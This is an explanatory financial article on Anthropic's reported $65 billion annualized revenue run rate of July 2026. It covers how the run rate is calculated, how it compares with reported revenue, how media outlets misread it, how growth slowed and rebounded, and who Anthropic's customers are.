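# Anthropic's $65 billion revenue run rate of July 2026

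## The August 2026 report and the terms needed to read it

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company, based in San Francisco, that develops and sells Claude, a family of AI models that write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out tasks. Former researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded the company in 2021, according to Techzine. On August 17, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's revenue had reached a "run rate" of more than $65 billion a year by the end of July. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) followed a few hours later. Other outlets repeated the number within a day, but a few treated it as money Anthropic had already earned, and at least one misstated the past year's growth by a factor of about two.

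Dario Amodei is the company's chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is its president. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on October 26 to sell shares to the public, describes it as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Such a company has to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI.

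Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023 and charges for it in two main ways. Businesses and software developers connect their own programs to Claude through an API (application programming interface) and pay according to how much text their software sends to the model and receives back. Individuals can instead pay a fixed subscription fee for plans such as Pro and Max. A heavy API user's payment next month is harder to predict than a subscriber's. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* that the revenue "looks repeatable but not necessarily contractual."

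### Run rate, revenue and operating profit

A run rate, also called annualized revenue or, loosely, ARR, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Reported revenue is what a company has earned over a stated period, such as a quarter, counted under US accounting rules (GAAP). Operating profit is that revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, taxes and changes in the value of financial instruments. If those costs exceed the revenue, the company has an operating loss.

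Suppose a small software firm sells $1.0 million of its product in April, $1.2 million in May and $1.5 million in June. Its revenue for the second quarter is $3.7 million. Its run rate at the end of June, based on June alone, is 12 × $1.5 million, or $18 million. If the firm spent $3.9 million on wages, computers and other operating costs over the quarter, it also has an operating loss of $0.2 million. The firm can truthfully call itself an $18 million business even though it took in $3.7 million that quarter and lost money.

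The firm has not earned $18 million in any twelve-month period. It may never do so if customers leave in July, or it may earn far more if sales keep climbing. Journalists often define a run rate as a projection of annual revenue, which is fair as long as readers remember that it assumes sales will stay exactly where they are. Hardly anyone expects that of a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Anthropic also has forecasts, which are a different kind of number. Reuters reported in August that the company was projecting revenue of roughly $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028.

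Anthropic calculates its run rate in two parts, usage-based sales and subscriptions, and scales each up from about a month of business, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted in May.

A run rate also leaves out costs, so it doesn't show whether a company is profitable. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, its revenue rose by nearly half to $17.0 billion, but it had an operating loss of $567 million, as Rijo (2026) found in an amended version of the S-1 and reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

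The coverage also uses two measures that are easy to confuse with operating profit. *Adjusted* operating profit is Anthropic's own measure, which excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions, so it can be positive while ordinary operating profit is negative. Net profit or loss is what remains after the items that operating profit excludes, and for Anthropic it differs greatly from operating profit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that the October filing showed revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. That loss does not measure the cost of running Claude. Anthropic spends far less than the six dollars or so per dollar of revenue that the loss would imply.

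### How the figure came out

The leak of the run rate was the second in four days. The first came on Friday, August 14, when Bloomberg reported on documents that Anthropic had prepared for prospective investors. *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) reported preliminary revenue of more than $11.5 billion for April through June, compared with $4.73 billion in the first quarter and $787 million in the second quarter of 2025. The documents also showed positive adjusted operating income. Bloomberg's reporters warned that the figures could change, and an Anthropic representative declined to comment.

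Those numbers held up. The two quarters add up to a little over $16.2 billion, and the S-1 gave $16.3 billion for the half-year.

The $65 billion figure followed on Monday. Reuters attributed it to one unnamed person, who said that Anthropic had shared it with investors as part of its ongoing financial updates. *Anthropic Revenue Run Rate Hits $65 Billion* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that CNBC had three anonymous sources, who said the update was given the weekend before. These reports are decent evidence that Anthropic gave investors the number, but weaker evidence that the number was right, since all of the sources were presumably repeating what the company had told them.

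As of mid-August, Anthropic had not publicly confirmed the $65 billion figure. It told its investors privately, and some of them or people close to them told reporters. The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* correctly noted that the company had not published the figure or formally disclosed it. Baystreet.ca's *Anthropic's Annualized Revenue Hits $65 Billion* attributes the statement to Anthropic itself, as if it had made an announcement. "Anthropic disclosed" is accurate only if the reader understands that the disclosure was to investors.

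That sets the July number apart from the run rates reported before and after it. Anthropic (2026) announced on May 28 that its run rate had crossed $47 billion earlier that month. A later run rate, about $81 billion as of October 31, appeared in an SEC filing, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Anthropic did not put its name to the July figure, and no regulator's rules governed it. It also came out while Anthropic was seeking buyers for its shares. The Next Web's advice to treat such numbers as a rough guide was sensible in August.

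It also raised a more specific doubt. Four quarters like the second would bring in about $46 billion, so a $65 billion run rate means that sales in July were much higher than in the months before. Growth explains most of the gap. When a company's sales rise steadily through a quarter, the quarter's total reflects the pace near its middle, in this case mid-May. In May, Anthropic had put its run rate at just over $47 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold*, had noted the match between this figure and the annualized second-quarter revenue even before the $65 billion figure came out. Reaching $65 billion by the end of July, about two and a half months later, takes a rise of 38%, which is steep but slower than Anthropic's growth earlier in the year.

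The third-quarter results allow a better check. A pace of $65 billion a year is $16.25 billion over three months. Anthropic's revenue for July through September was $17.0 billion, which is roughly consistent with sales reaching the reported pace at the end of July and then rising more slowly. The comparison can't verify the figure to the nearest billion, and it assumes that Anthropic counts sales the same way for both measures. But if the July figure had been badly inflated, sales in August and September would have had to be extraordinarily high for the quarter to reach $17.0 billion.

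### Three ways to misread it

The simplest mistake is to drop the words "run rate". Edwards (2026), in *Anthropic's annual revenue run rate reportedly hits $65 billion*, used the right term in the headline but ran the item under the line "Anthropic books $65 billion in revenues." Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. Even if it earned revenue at the full $65 billion annual pace throughout July, that would add only $5.4 billion, for a seven-month total of less than $22 billion.

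International Business Times made a similar mistake when it wrote that Anthropic "generated roughly $10 billion in actual revenue during all of 2025." The run rate climbed from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to about $9 billion at the end. Revenue for the whole year could not have exceeded that final run rate, which annualizes the month with the highest sales. The $10 billion is probably the year-end run rate, rounded up and mislabeled.

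The second kind of confusion arises because Anthropic also raised $65 billion from investors in May 2026, in a funding round called Series H that valued the company at $965 billion. The matching figures are a coincidence. The funding is a lump sum that investors paid for a stake in the company, while the run rate is a pace of sales to customers. Reuters mentioned both $65 billion figures in the same short article, and Anthropic published its $47 billion run rate in the May funding announcement. A headline that pairs Anthropic with $65 billion usually refers to the funding if it dates from late May, and to the run rate if it dates from mid-August or later.

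Anthropic's run rate grew about sevenfold in seven months, from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion in July 2026, a factor of about 7.2. Reuters measured the increase from the end of 2025, as did Axios in *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). International Business Times gave the wrong starting date when it called the July figure "a sevenfold increase from a year earlier."

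The technology news site The Information reported on July 1, 2025 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $4 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion*. When Anthropic announced a funding round that September, it said its run rate had passed $5 billion by August. The run rate at the end of July 2025 was therefore somewhere around $4 billion to $5 billion, and it grew roughly 13-fold to 16-fold over the following year.

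Reported revenue supports the same conclusion. Second-quarter revenue rose from $787 million in 2025 to more than $11.5 billion in 2026, a factor of at least 14.6. International Business Times cited this fourteenfold rise in the same article as the sevenfold rise in run rate, but the two are hard to reconcile over the same twelve months. If the run rate had grown only sevenfold since July 2025, it would have been about $9 billion then, or $2.3 billion a quarter, nearly three times Anthropic's revenue in the quarter that had just ended.

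The wrong date makes Anthropic's growth look much slower than it was. Sevenfold growth over twelve months requires an average increase of about 18% a month, with sales doubling roughly every four months. Over seven months, it requires about 33% a month, with sales doubling roughly every two and a half months.

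## How Anthropic calculates its run rate

The small software firm in the example above annualized its sales by multiplying June's by 12. Anthropic's method has an extra step because the company sells Claude in two ways. For customers who pay by use, Anthropic adds up the last 28 days of charges, which it calls consumption fees, and multiplies by 13. For subscribers, it takes one month of fees and multiplies by 12. The run rate is the sum of the two:

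run rate = (13 × consumption fees of the last 28 days) + (12 × monthly subscription fees)

*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) takes this formula from the version of the S-1 that Anthropic filed on November 10. The Breakingviews column that Willison quoted in May gave the same formula. Anthropic therefore probably didn't change its definition between May and November, and the July figure is presumably calculated the same way. A consistent definition matters because a company can raise its run rate by redefining it, and outsiders may never notice.

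### Why 13 and 12

Twenty-eight days is four weeks, and 13 of those periods make 364 days, which is close enough to a year. Unlike calendar months, 28-day periods all have the same length and contain four of each day of the week. The mix of days matters because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which presumably use Claude less at weekends. July 2026 had 23 weekdays and August had 21. If customers used Claude the same amount every weekday and not at all at weekends, Anthropic's usage sales would fall by 9% from July to August. Similarly, a service with constant daily use would sell 11% more in March than in February, which is three days shorter.

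Subscriptions don't have this problem. Someone on a monthly plan pays the same fee in February as in March, and pays it 12 times a year, so multiplying by 13 would count one payment too many.

### How far one unusual month moves the figure

Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic's customers were charged $4.1 billion in consumption fees over 28 days and its subscribers paid $975 million in a month. The usage part is 13 × $4.1 billion, or $53.3 billion. The subscription part is 12 × $975 million, or $11.7 billion. The run rate is the sum of the two, $65.0 billion.

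Now change the usage and leave the subscriptions alone:

| Invented case | Consumption fees, 28 days | × 13 | Subscriptions × 12 | Run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $4.10 billion | $53.3 billion | $11.7 billion | $65.0 billion |
| Usage 10% higher | $4.51 billion | $58.6 billion | $11.7 billion | $70.3 billion |
| Usage 10% lower | $3.69 billion | $48.0 billion | $11.7 billion | $59.7 billion |
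| Usage at half its normal level for one week | $3.59 billion | $46.6 billion | $11.7 billion | $58.3 billion |

In the second row, Anthropic has sold an extra $410 million of Claude in four weeks, which adds $5.3 billion to its run rate because four-week revenue is multiplied by 13. If the extra demand was a one-off, the run rate drops back once those four weeks leave the window. The $410 million stays in reported revenue, where it is counted only once.

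A single customer could in principle raise the run rate noticeably. In May, Willison (2026) cited an Axios item in which an AI consultant described a client that had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude. Willison multiplied by 12 and got an extra $6 billion of run rate. Anthropic's formula would add as much as $6.5 billion, if all the spending fell within 28 days and Anthropic billed it by use. The story is anonymous and doubtful, because at May's run rate of $47 billion the client would have accounted for about an eighth of Anthropic's sales that month. But any large bill that a customer doesn't intend to repeat would raise the run rate in the same way.

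### Anthropic's own warnings

Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 that the run rate does not replace revenue under GAAP and that actual revenue may differ materially. It also states that the figure comes from internal data that no outside party has verified, as EconoTimes reported. Investors therefore have to rely on Anthropic's own records of what customers used and what they owed. Those records provide some evidence, because a company that knowingly gives investors false numbers risks being sued for securities fraud, but they are weaker evidence than an auditor's opinion.

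The figure is also not a forecast. According to Ehsan, Anthropic expects its run rate's growth to slow, possibly sharply. Slower growth would still leave sales above the current pace, so this warning matters most to people who extrapolate from the last few months. A run rate can also overstate future sales if prices fall, because multiplying last month's fees by 13 assumes that both prices and usage stay the same. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

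Anthropic also mentions holidays as a source of error. A window that ends on New Year's Eve includes Christmas week, when many offices are closed, and the formula counts that week as if it happened 13 times a year. Holidays probably had little effect on the July figure. If Anthropic calculated it on the last day of the month, the window began on Saturday, July 4, the day after most US offices closed for Independence Day. A broader summer slowdown is harder to rule out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions claims that usage falls seasonally in the third quarter, though he puts more weight on competition and on customers' dislike of some Claude models. If those claims are right, the season made the July run rate a little low, if anything.

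Anthropic adds that the run rate can include fees from customers whom it later finds to have broken its usage policies.

### Which filing first gave a run rate

Anthropic published the definition before it published a number. The original S-1, of October 26, had financial results only up to June 30. Mowshowitz disagreed with people who accused the company of hiding a weak third quarter, because it had had only 26 days to prepare third-quarter results to the standard an S-1 requires. He expected them in the next amendment. Amendment No. 1 included them a week later but, as Rijo noted, left the run rate as of October 31 blank. October 31 had been only two days before, so the blank is not suspicious either.

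Amendment No. 2, of November 10, filled it in with about $81 billion. That was the first run rate in Anthropic's public filings.

None of the filings appears to state the July figure. Ehsan and EconoTimes went through the November 10 amendment and reported a run rate for October 31 but none for July. Readers can therefore check the $65 billion only indirectly, against the revenue reported in the filings.

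### Why the run rate is so far above the past year's revenue

The $65 billion run rate reported for July 2026 is more than three times Anthropic's trailing revenue, which is what the company earned over the twelve months through June 30. Anthropic earned $4.585 billion in 2025, according to the research firm Sacra, and $1.16 billion of that came in the first half, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). That leaves about $3.4 billion for the second half. Adding the $16.3 billion from the first half of 2026 gives trailing revenue of about $19.7 billion.

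This is what fast growth does to the two measures. Trailing revenue includes months when the company was a fraction of its present size, while the run rate uses only the latest one. If monthly sales grow at a constant rate *g*, and the run rate is 12 times the latest month, then

run rate ÷ trailing revenue = 12 ÷ [1 + 1/(1+*g*) + 1/(1+*g*)² + … + 1/(1+*g*)¹¹]

With no growth, every term in the brackets equals 1 and the two measures are the same. At 10% growth a month, the run rate is 1.6 times trailing revenue, and at 20% it is about 2.3 times. At 33% a month, roughly Anthropic's average over the first seven months of 2026, it is 3.1 times. Anthropic's actual ratio was a little higher, partly because the $19.7 billion covers a period that ends a month before the run rate's. If a company's sales are shrinking, its run rate is lower than its trailing revenue.

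The gap between run rate and trailing revenue narrows as growth slows. By September 30, Anthropic's run rate of about $71 billion was only twice its trailing revenue of about $35.3 billion. A large gap doesn't show whether a run rate is accurate, because either fast growth or an invented figure could produce one.

### Checking July against the third quarter

A single quarter is a better test because sales change much less in three months than in twelve. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, or about $67.8 billion annualized. That is between the run rates at the end of July (more than $65 billion) and the end of September (about $71 billion), as expected if sales rose through the quarter.

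A 28-day window ending on July 31 has its midpoint around July 17, and one ending on September 30 has its midpoint around September 16. If the run rate rose in a straight line from $65 billion to $71 billion between those dates, it was about $67.9 billion on August 15, the midpoint of the quarter. That is almost exactly the quarter's annualized revenue, though the match is this close partly by luck. All the run rates are rounded, and multiplying revenue from a 92-day quarter by four slightly overstates a year's revenue. Correcting for the quarter's length lowers the annualized revenue to $67.3 billion, which is still within 1% of the estimated run rate.

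Anthropic's total for the quarter limits how far below $65 billion the July pace could have been. If the pace had been $55 billion, Anthropic would have earned about $4.6 billion in July and needed $12.4 billion in August and September to reach that total. Those two months would have had to average $74 billion a year, which is higher than the estimate for the end of September. A July pace of $60 billion is nearly as hard to defend, because August and September would have had to average about $72 billion. Sales would have had to jump by a fifth at the start of August and then stop growing.

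The test is much less able to catch small errors, because Anthropic has reported revenue for the quarter as a whole, and many sequences of monthly sales add up to $16.956 billion. A July pace of $63 billion would fit that total if growth was only slightly faster afterward. A pace of $68 billion would also fit if August was slow and sales recovered in September.

The inputs have weaknesses too. The $71 billion for September is less certain than it looks. Ehsan presents it as the publication's own calculation, whereas *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) gives "roughly $71 billion" for late September without calling it an outside estimate. If the calculation started from third-quarter revenue, using it to check July against third-quarter revenue is partly circular. The revenue figure comes from unaudited interim statements, though Anthropic is legally responsible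 for them. The comparison also assumes that Anthropic counts sales made through cloud companies the same way in both measures.

Even so, a sudden surge in revenue after July would be odd in a quarter when revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%. The reported figure was probably right to within a few billion dollars. A more precise check would require monthly revenue figures or the usage and subscription fees for July.

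## How the run rate grew from 2024 to October 2026

Anthropic's run rate rose from about $1 billion at the end of 2024 to about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. It grew fastest between February and May 2026. Growth had slowed by July, slowed much more in August and September, and recovered in October.

*Anthropic Revenue Hit 14 Billion Run Rate by February 2026* (Walker, 2026) puts the run rate at $1 billion in January 2025 and $100 million in January 2023. The 2023 date is probably a year too early, because Anthropic didn't launch Claude until March of that year. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) reports that the run rate had grown more than tenfold a year for three years, which fits $100 million in January 2024 much better.

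Anthropic announced the figures for February, April and May 2026 itself, alongside funding rounds and a computing deal, and Willison collected them.

| Date | Run rate | Source | Growth per month since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | about $1 billion | Walker | |
| July 1, 2025 | $4 billion | The Information | 26% |
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | Anthropic, quoted by Willison | 14% |
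| February 12, 2026 | $14 billion | Anthropic, reported by Axios | 37% |
| April 6, 2026 | over $30 billion | Anthropic, quoted by Willison | 55% |
| May 2026 | over $47 billion | Anthropic, quoted by Willison | 42% |
| End of July 2026 | over $65 billion | Unnamed source, Reuters | 14% |
| September 30, 2026 | about $71 billion | Ehsan's calculation | 4.5% |
| October 31, 2026 | about $81 billion | SEC filing, reported by EconoTimes | 14% |

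The growth rates for the spring are rough, because Anthropic announced each milestone some time after passing it. The run rate could have crossed $47 billion at any point from May 1 to May 28, which would put growth from May to July between 11% and 17% a month. The table assumes it crossed in the middle of May. Treating May to July as two months gives about 18% a month.

On any of these assumptions, the monthly growth rate had fallen by more than half before the run rate reached $65 billion, and it fell again afterward. If the average monthly growth of 33% between December and July had continued, the run rate would have reached about $150 billion by the end of October. Even at the slower pace of early summer, it would have reached $96 billion.

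### Quarterly revenue

Reported revenue shows the same slowdown with firmer numbers. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the S-1, gives enough totals to extend the quarterly series back to the start of 2025. The figures for the first and fourth quarters of 2025 come from subtraction. For example, Anthropic's revenue was $4.585 billion in all of 2025 and $2.545 billion in the first nine months, which leaves $2.04 billion for the fourth quarter.

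| Quarter | Revenue | Increase in dollars | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | $0.41 billion | 109% |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | $0.60 billion | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | $0.66 billion | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | $2.69 billion | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.82 billion | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $5.40 billion | 47% |

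Anthropic's growth had slowed before, falling to 48% at the end of 2025, and its revenue then more than doubled in each of the next two quarters. One slow quarter is therefore poor evidence that the boom has ended, though doubling is much harder from $17 billion in quarterly sales than from $2 billion. The third quarter of 2026 was also the first in the series in which revenue rose by fewer dollars than in the previous quarter. The second quarter, by contrast, had beaten the $10.9 billion projection in The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*.

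The slowdown may have started before July, the first month of the quarter in which growth fell from 144% to 47%. A quarter's revenue reflects sales around its midpoint, so the 144% mostly measures growth from mid-February to mid-May, when the run rate rose from $14 billion to $47 billion. The 47% measures growth from mid-May to mid-August, and about half of that period came before July.

Prospective investors learned of the slowdown on October 14, when Anthropic told them at a private meeting that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, noted that the Financial Times's anonymous source hadn't explained whether this was gross or net revenue. Commentators immediately used the figure and the July run rate to estimate growth since July. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*,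 divided $65 billion by 12 to get about $5.4 billion for July and concluded that Anthropic had "barely" grown from July to September.

The financial blog ZeroHedge did a similar calculation, which 赵, in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, relayed to Chinese readers. If sales grew at a constant monthly rate *g* after July, then

5.42 × [(1 + *g*) + (1 + *g*)²] = 16.8 − 5.42

and *g* is 3.4%. ZeroHedge also tried treating $65 billion as the pace on the last day of July, which makes July's own revenue smaller and raises *g* to 6.6%. Anthropic's formula favors the lower estimate, because a 28-day window ending on July 31 covers nearly all of July.

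Small errors in the quarter's revenue change *g* a lot. Anthropic reported $16.956 billion in its filing, less than 1% above the leaked number, and using that figure raises *g* from 3.4% to 4.3%, close to the 4.5% a month implied by the run rates. Growth is much slower than in the spring, but Blodget's "flattened" overstates the slowdown, since sales that grow 4.3% a month rise by about two-thirds in a year.

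### What drove the growth

In its announcements, Anthropic attributed the growth mostly to adoption by large companies. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Hits $30 Billion Run Rate as Enterprise Demand Accelerates* describes businesses moving from early chatbot experiments to using AI in software development, customer support and internal data work. Software development probably mattered most. *AI交易，增速开始不及预期* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅, credits Claude's strength in programming for the rapid growth in business customers in the first half of the year.

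Existing customers also spent much more. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% as of September 30, according to Rijo, meaning that customers from a year earlier were now paying about nine times as much. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the year, so most of the increase came from customers it already had.

A customer can spend much more on Claude without hiring anyone, because Anthropic bills by the token, a small chunk of text. Businesses increasingly use Claude in agents, programs that let a model work through a task in many steps, reading files and checking its own results. Each step uses tokens. In Morningstar's interview, the PitchBook analyst Rolfes said customers were running more agents, on longer tasks, with more tokens per task.

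### Causes of the slowdown that Anthropic has named

Anthropic attributes its third-quarter growth to higher usage, partly offset by $600 million lost to price cuts on new models and contractual discounts. Without that loss, revenue would have been about $17.6 billion and growth 52%. Lower prices therefore account for about five of the 97 percentage points by which growth fell. The true effect is probably smaller, because customers presumably used the models more at the lower prices.

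The company also turned away some business by restricting distillation, in which other developers train their own models on Claude's output. According to 虎嗅, Anthropic told investors that 5% to 7% of its revenue was related to distillation and that it had sharply restricted this use in the third quarter. Sacra probably describes the same revenue, but defines it more broadly as revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from customers who broke Anthropic's usage policy or commercial terms.

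If these customers brought in 7% of second-quarter revenue and nothing in the third quarter, revenue from everyone else would have grown by 58%, or by 63% with the $600 million added back. The restricted customers' share may have been larger before the restrictions, but even at 14%, the adjusted growth rate would be only 77%. The two causes Anthropic has named contributed to the fall from 144%, but they leave most of it unexplained.

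### Causes that commentators infer

Competition is the most common explanation. 虎嗅 points to a model that OpenAI released in July, and to Meta and Microsoft, two important Anthropic customers that had begun to rely more on their own AI tools. Joey Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that investors had spent three months lowering their estimates of Anthropic's run rate. Mowshowitz also blames Anthropic's products, writing that people disliked three successive versions of its Opus model (4.7, 4.8 and 5) and that the more powerful Fable had problems with data retention.

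Some usage data supports this. According to Sacra, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth by tokens processed on OpenRouter in the week ending August 18. OpenRouter is a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The ranking is weak evidence about revenue because it counts tokens rather than dollars, and large businesses often buy from Anthropic directly or through a cloud company.

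赵 puts more weight on prices, citing an index that had the price of Anthropic's tokens at a record low and data from the payments company Ramp that showed AI use still rising while spending was flat at best. Price cuts on Claude itself can't be the main reason, because they and the discounts together cost $600 million, under 4% of the quarter's revenue. But customers could still have moved work to cheaper rivals, including Chinese models that anyone can download and run. Those losses would appear as lower usage and wouldn't be included in the $600 million.

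Blodget considers the possibility that Anthropic couldn't keep up with demand, which would be a much better problem to have. The company did spend $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute, which it says costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It would hardly have paid that premium if it had idle computers. But the purchases also added capacity it could sell, and Anthropic cites them to explain its operating loss, not its slower growth.

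Seasonality is a weaker explanation. Blodget accepts that August tends to be slow but argues that growth should have recovered in September. The June suspension of two Claude models may also have lost Anthropic some sales, though it began well before the slowest months.

Competition probably did the most damage, judging by the timing and how many observers mention it, but nobody outside Anthropic has the customer data to measure its effect.

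### The October rebound

Anthropic's run rate rose by about $10 billion, or 14%, in October. That dollar increase was more than three times the monthly average for August and September. On October 28, two weeks before Anthropic published the October figure, Mowshowitz predicted that growth would probably pick up in the fourth quarter.

The size of the rebound depends on the September figure, which is the least certain in the series. ZeroHedge's estimates for the end of September ranged from $69 billion to $74 billion, and SemiAnalysis also estimated $74 billion in mid-October. If the run rate was $74 billion at the end of September, it grew about 7% a month in August and September and 9% in October, so there was hardly any rebound. If it was $69 billion, it grew about 3% a month in August and September and 17% in October. The average growth rate from the end of July to the end of October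 doesn't depend on the September figure. It was 7.6% a month, about half the pace of early summer.

Neither Ehsan nor EconoTimes reports any explanation from Anthropic for the October increase. New models are a plausible cause, since by November the company was selling Opus 5.5, the successor to the versions that Mowshowitz says people disliked. Labor Day, when most US offices close, may also have contributed by lowering the September estimate. If that estimate reflects the 28 days ending on September 30, losing one of the 20 weekdays could account for up to four of October's 14 percentage points of growth.

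No run rate later than October's seems to be public. Sacra's profile includes events from November but still gives October's run rate, rounded to $80 billion, as the latest.

### Growth from here

In October, a month before it warned of slower growth in its November 10 filing, Anthropic told investors to expect a run rate of about $110 billion by the end of 2026, according to an attendee at the meeting whom Reuters quoted and 虎嗅 cites. To get there from $81 billion, the run rate would have to grow about 17% a month in November and December, faster than in October. Growth of 11% a month would bring it to $100 billion, which some investors had expected Anthropic to pass easily, and 5% would bring it to about $89 billion, ZeroHedge's projection of the third-quarter trend.

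Anthropic's longer-term plans require slower growth. To meet the 2028 revenue forecast that Reuters reported in August, $190 billion to $200 billion, the run rate would need to grow by an average of about 4.5% a month from October 2026 to the middle of 2028. It grew at that pace in August and September, the two months that disappointed investors.

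## Who pays Anthropic and for what

By the usual estimate, businesses supply about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and the customer figures in the S-1 suggest that this is about right or slightly low. Businesses pay mostly by use, so they can multiply their spending within months and cut it just as fast.

### The 80% business share

The 80% figure was circulating by June 2026, the month Anthropic confidentially filed its draft S-1, but its origin is unclear. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), a research note by Rolfes, uses it without giving a source. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* puts the share at more than 80%, and InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* puts it at about 85%. The figure probably came from Anthropic, since nobody else could have calculated it.

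These sources' figures cover different things. MediaPost's covers all revenue from "institutional enterprise clients", while the 75% to 85% given in 吕 (2026), *不到一年增长超七倍，Anthropic年化收入突破650亿美元*, covers only business use of the API. None of the sources defines a business customer, and many cases are borderline. A programmer might buy a $100 Max plan and have her employer reimburse it. The code editor Cursor, which Galileo Research's *Anthropic investment memo* (2026) lists among the adopters of Claude, is a business customer even when the person using it is a hobbyist.

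Anthropic (2025) claimed more than 300,000 business customers in September 2025, when its run rate was a little over $5 billion. If those customers supplied 80% of that revenue, they paid an average of about $13,000 a year, so the count must have included many small firms.

The S-1 splits revenue by how customers pay. In the first nine months of 2026, consumption fees brought in $26.3 billion, or 79%, and subscriptions $6.9 billion, or 21%, according to Sacra. The 79% measures something different from the 80% and doesn't confirm it, because businesses also buy subscriptions, such as the Team plan at $20 or more per person per month, and individual developers also pay by use. The Enterprise plan combines a fee for each user with a charge for that user's consumption.

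Customer size is a better check on the business share of revenue. Customers who spent at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September 30 supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. Practically all of them must be organizations, because the most expensive individual plan costs only $2,400 a year. The business share is therefore at least about 74%.

The other $9.2 billion came from about 40 million smaller customers, who paid an average of $230, close to the price of a year of Claude Pro. Most of them are presumably individuals, but some are small firms with bigger bills. Businesses would have to supply 23% of that $9.2 billion for the total business share to reach 80%, and 42% for it to reach 85%. The 80% share is quite plausible, and 85% is possible.

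### Claude Code and the cost of an agent

Rolfes told Morningstar that the biggest driver of Anthropic's growth was Claude Code, a programming agent that the company released as a research preview in February 2025. A developer gives it a task, such as fixing a bug, and it reads the code, edits files, runs tests and uses the results to decide what to do next. Developers can pay for it by subscription or by the token.

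An agent uses far more computation than a chat, partly because it takes more steps and partly because each step costs more than the last. The model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so the agent has to send it the instructions, the code and the record of everything done so far each time. If the agent starts with *c* tokens of material and each of its *n* steps adds *a* tokens to the record, the total input is

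*nc* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so long tasks get expensive quickly.

Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so a chat with a 1,000-token question and a 500-token answer costs 1.4 cents. Suppose instead that an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and takes 100 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens to the record, half of them written by the model. Because the agent resends the record at every step, it sends 6.95 million tokens in total. The model writes 50,000, and the bill is $28.80. Anthropic gives a discount on text that the model has already received. If that discount is 90%, the bill falls to about $4.20, which is 300 times the price of the chat.

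An engineer who handed Claude ten such tasks every working day would cost an employer nearly $900 a month. Enterprise users who don't write code cost an average of less than $75 a month, according to the S-1 figures reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic is trying to raise that average with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that it released in January 2026. The company tells investors that Cowork's adoption outpaced Claude Code's at the same stage, but the $75 average suggests that most office workers still use Claude lightly.

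### Claude Code's revenue

Claude Code's run rate was $1 billion in November 2025, according to InterCapital, and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, about 18% of Anthropic's $14 billion total that month. Galileo Research says Claude Code's run rate had more than doubled since January. If so, Claude Code accounted for at least a quarter of the $5 billion increase in Anthropic's total run rate since the end of 2025.

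Later coverage kept using the February figure. PitchBook's June note lists $2.5 billion for Claude Code alongside $47 billion for the whole company, though it adds that Claude Code's figure was growing. Dividing the February figure by July's $65 billion gives less than 4%, which would make Anthropic's best-known business product look minor. If Claude Code had kept its 18% share, its run rate would have been nearly $12 billion by the end of July. This figure is only illustrative, because nobody outside the company knows whether the share rose or fell.

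No newer figure seems to be public. One may be hard to define, since Anthropic would need a rule for dividing a $20 subscription between chat and programming. Claude Code's revenue also leaves out much of what customers pay for programming with Claude, because Cursor, GitHub and other toolmakers buy access to the models through the API for their own products.

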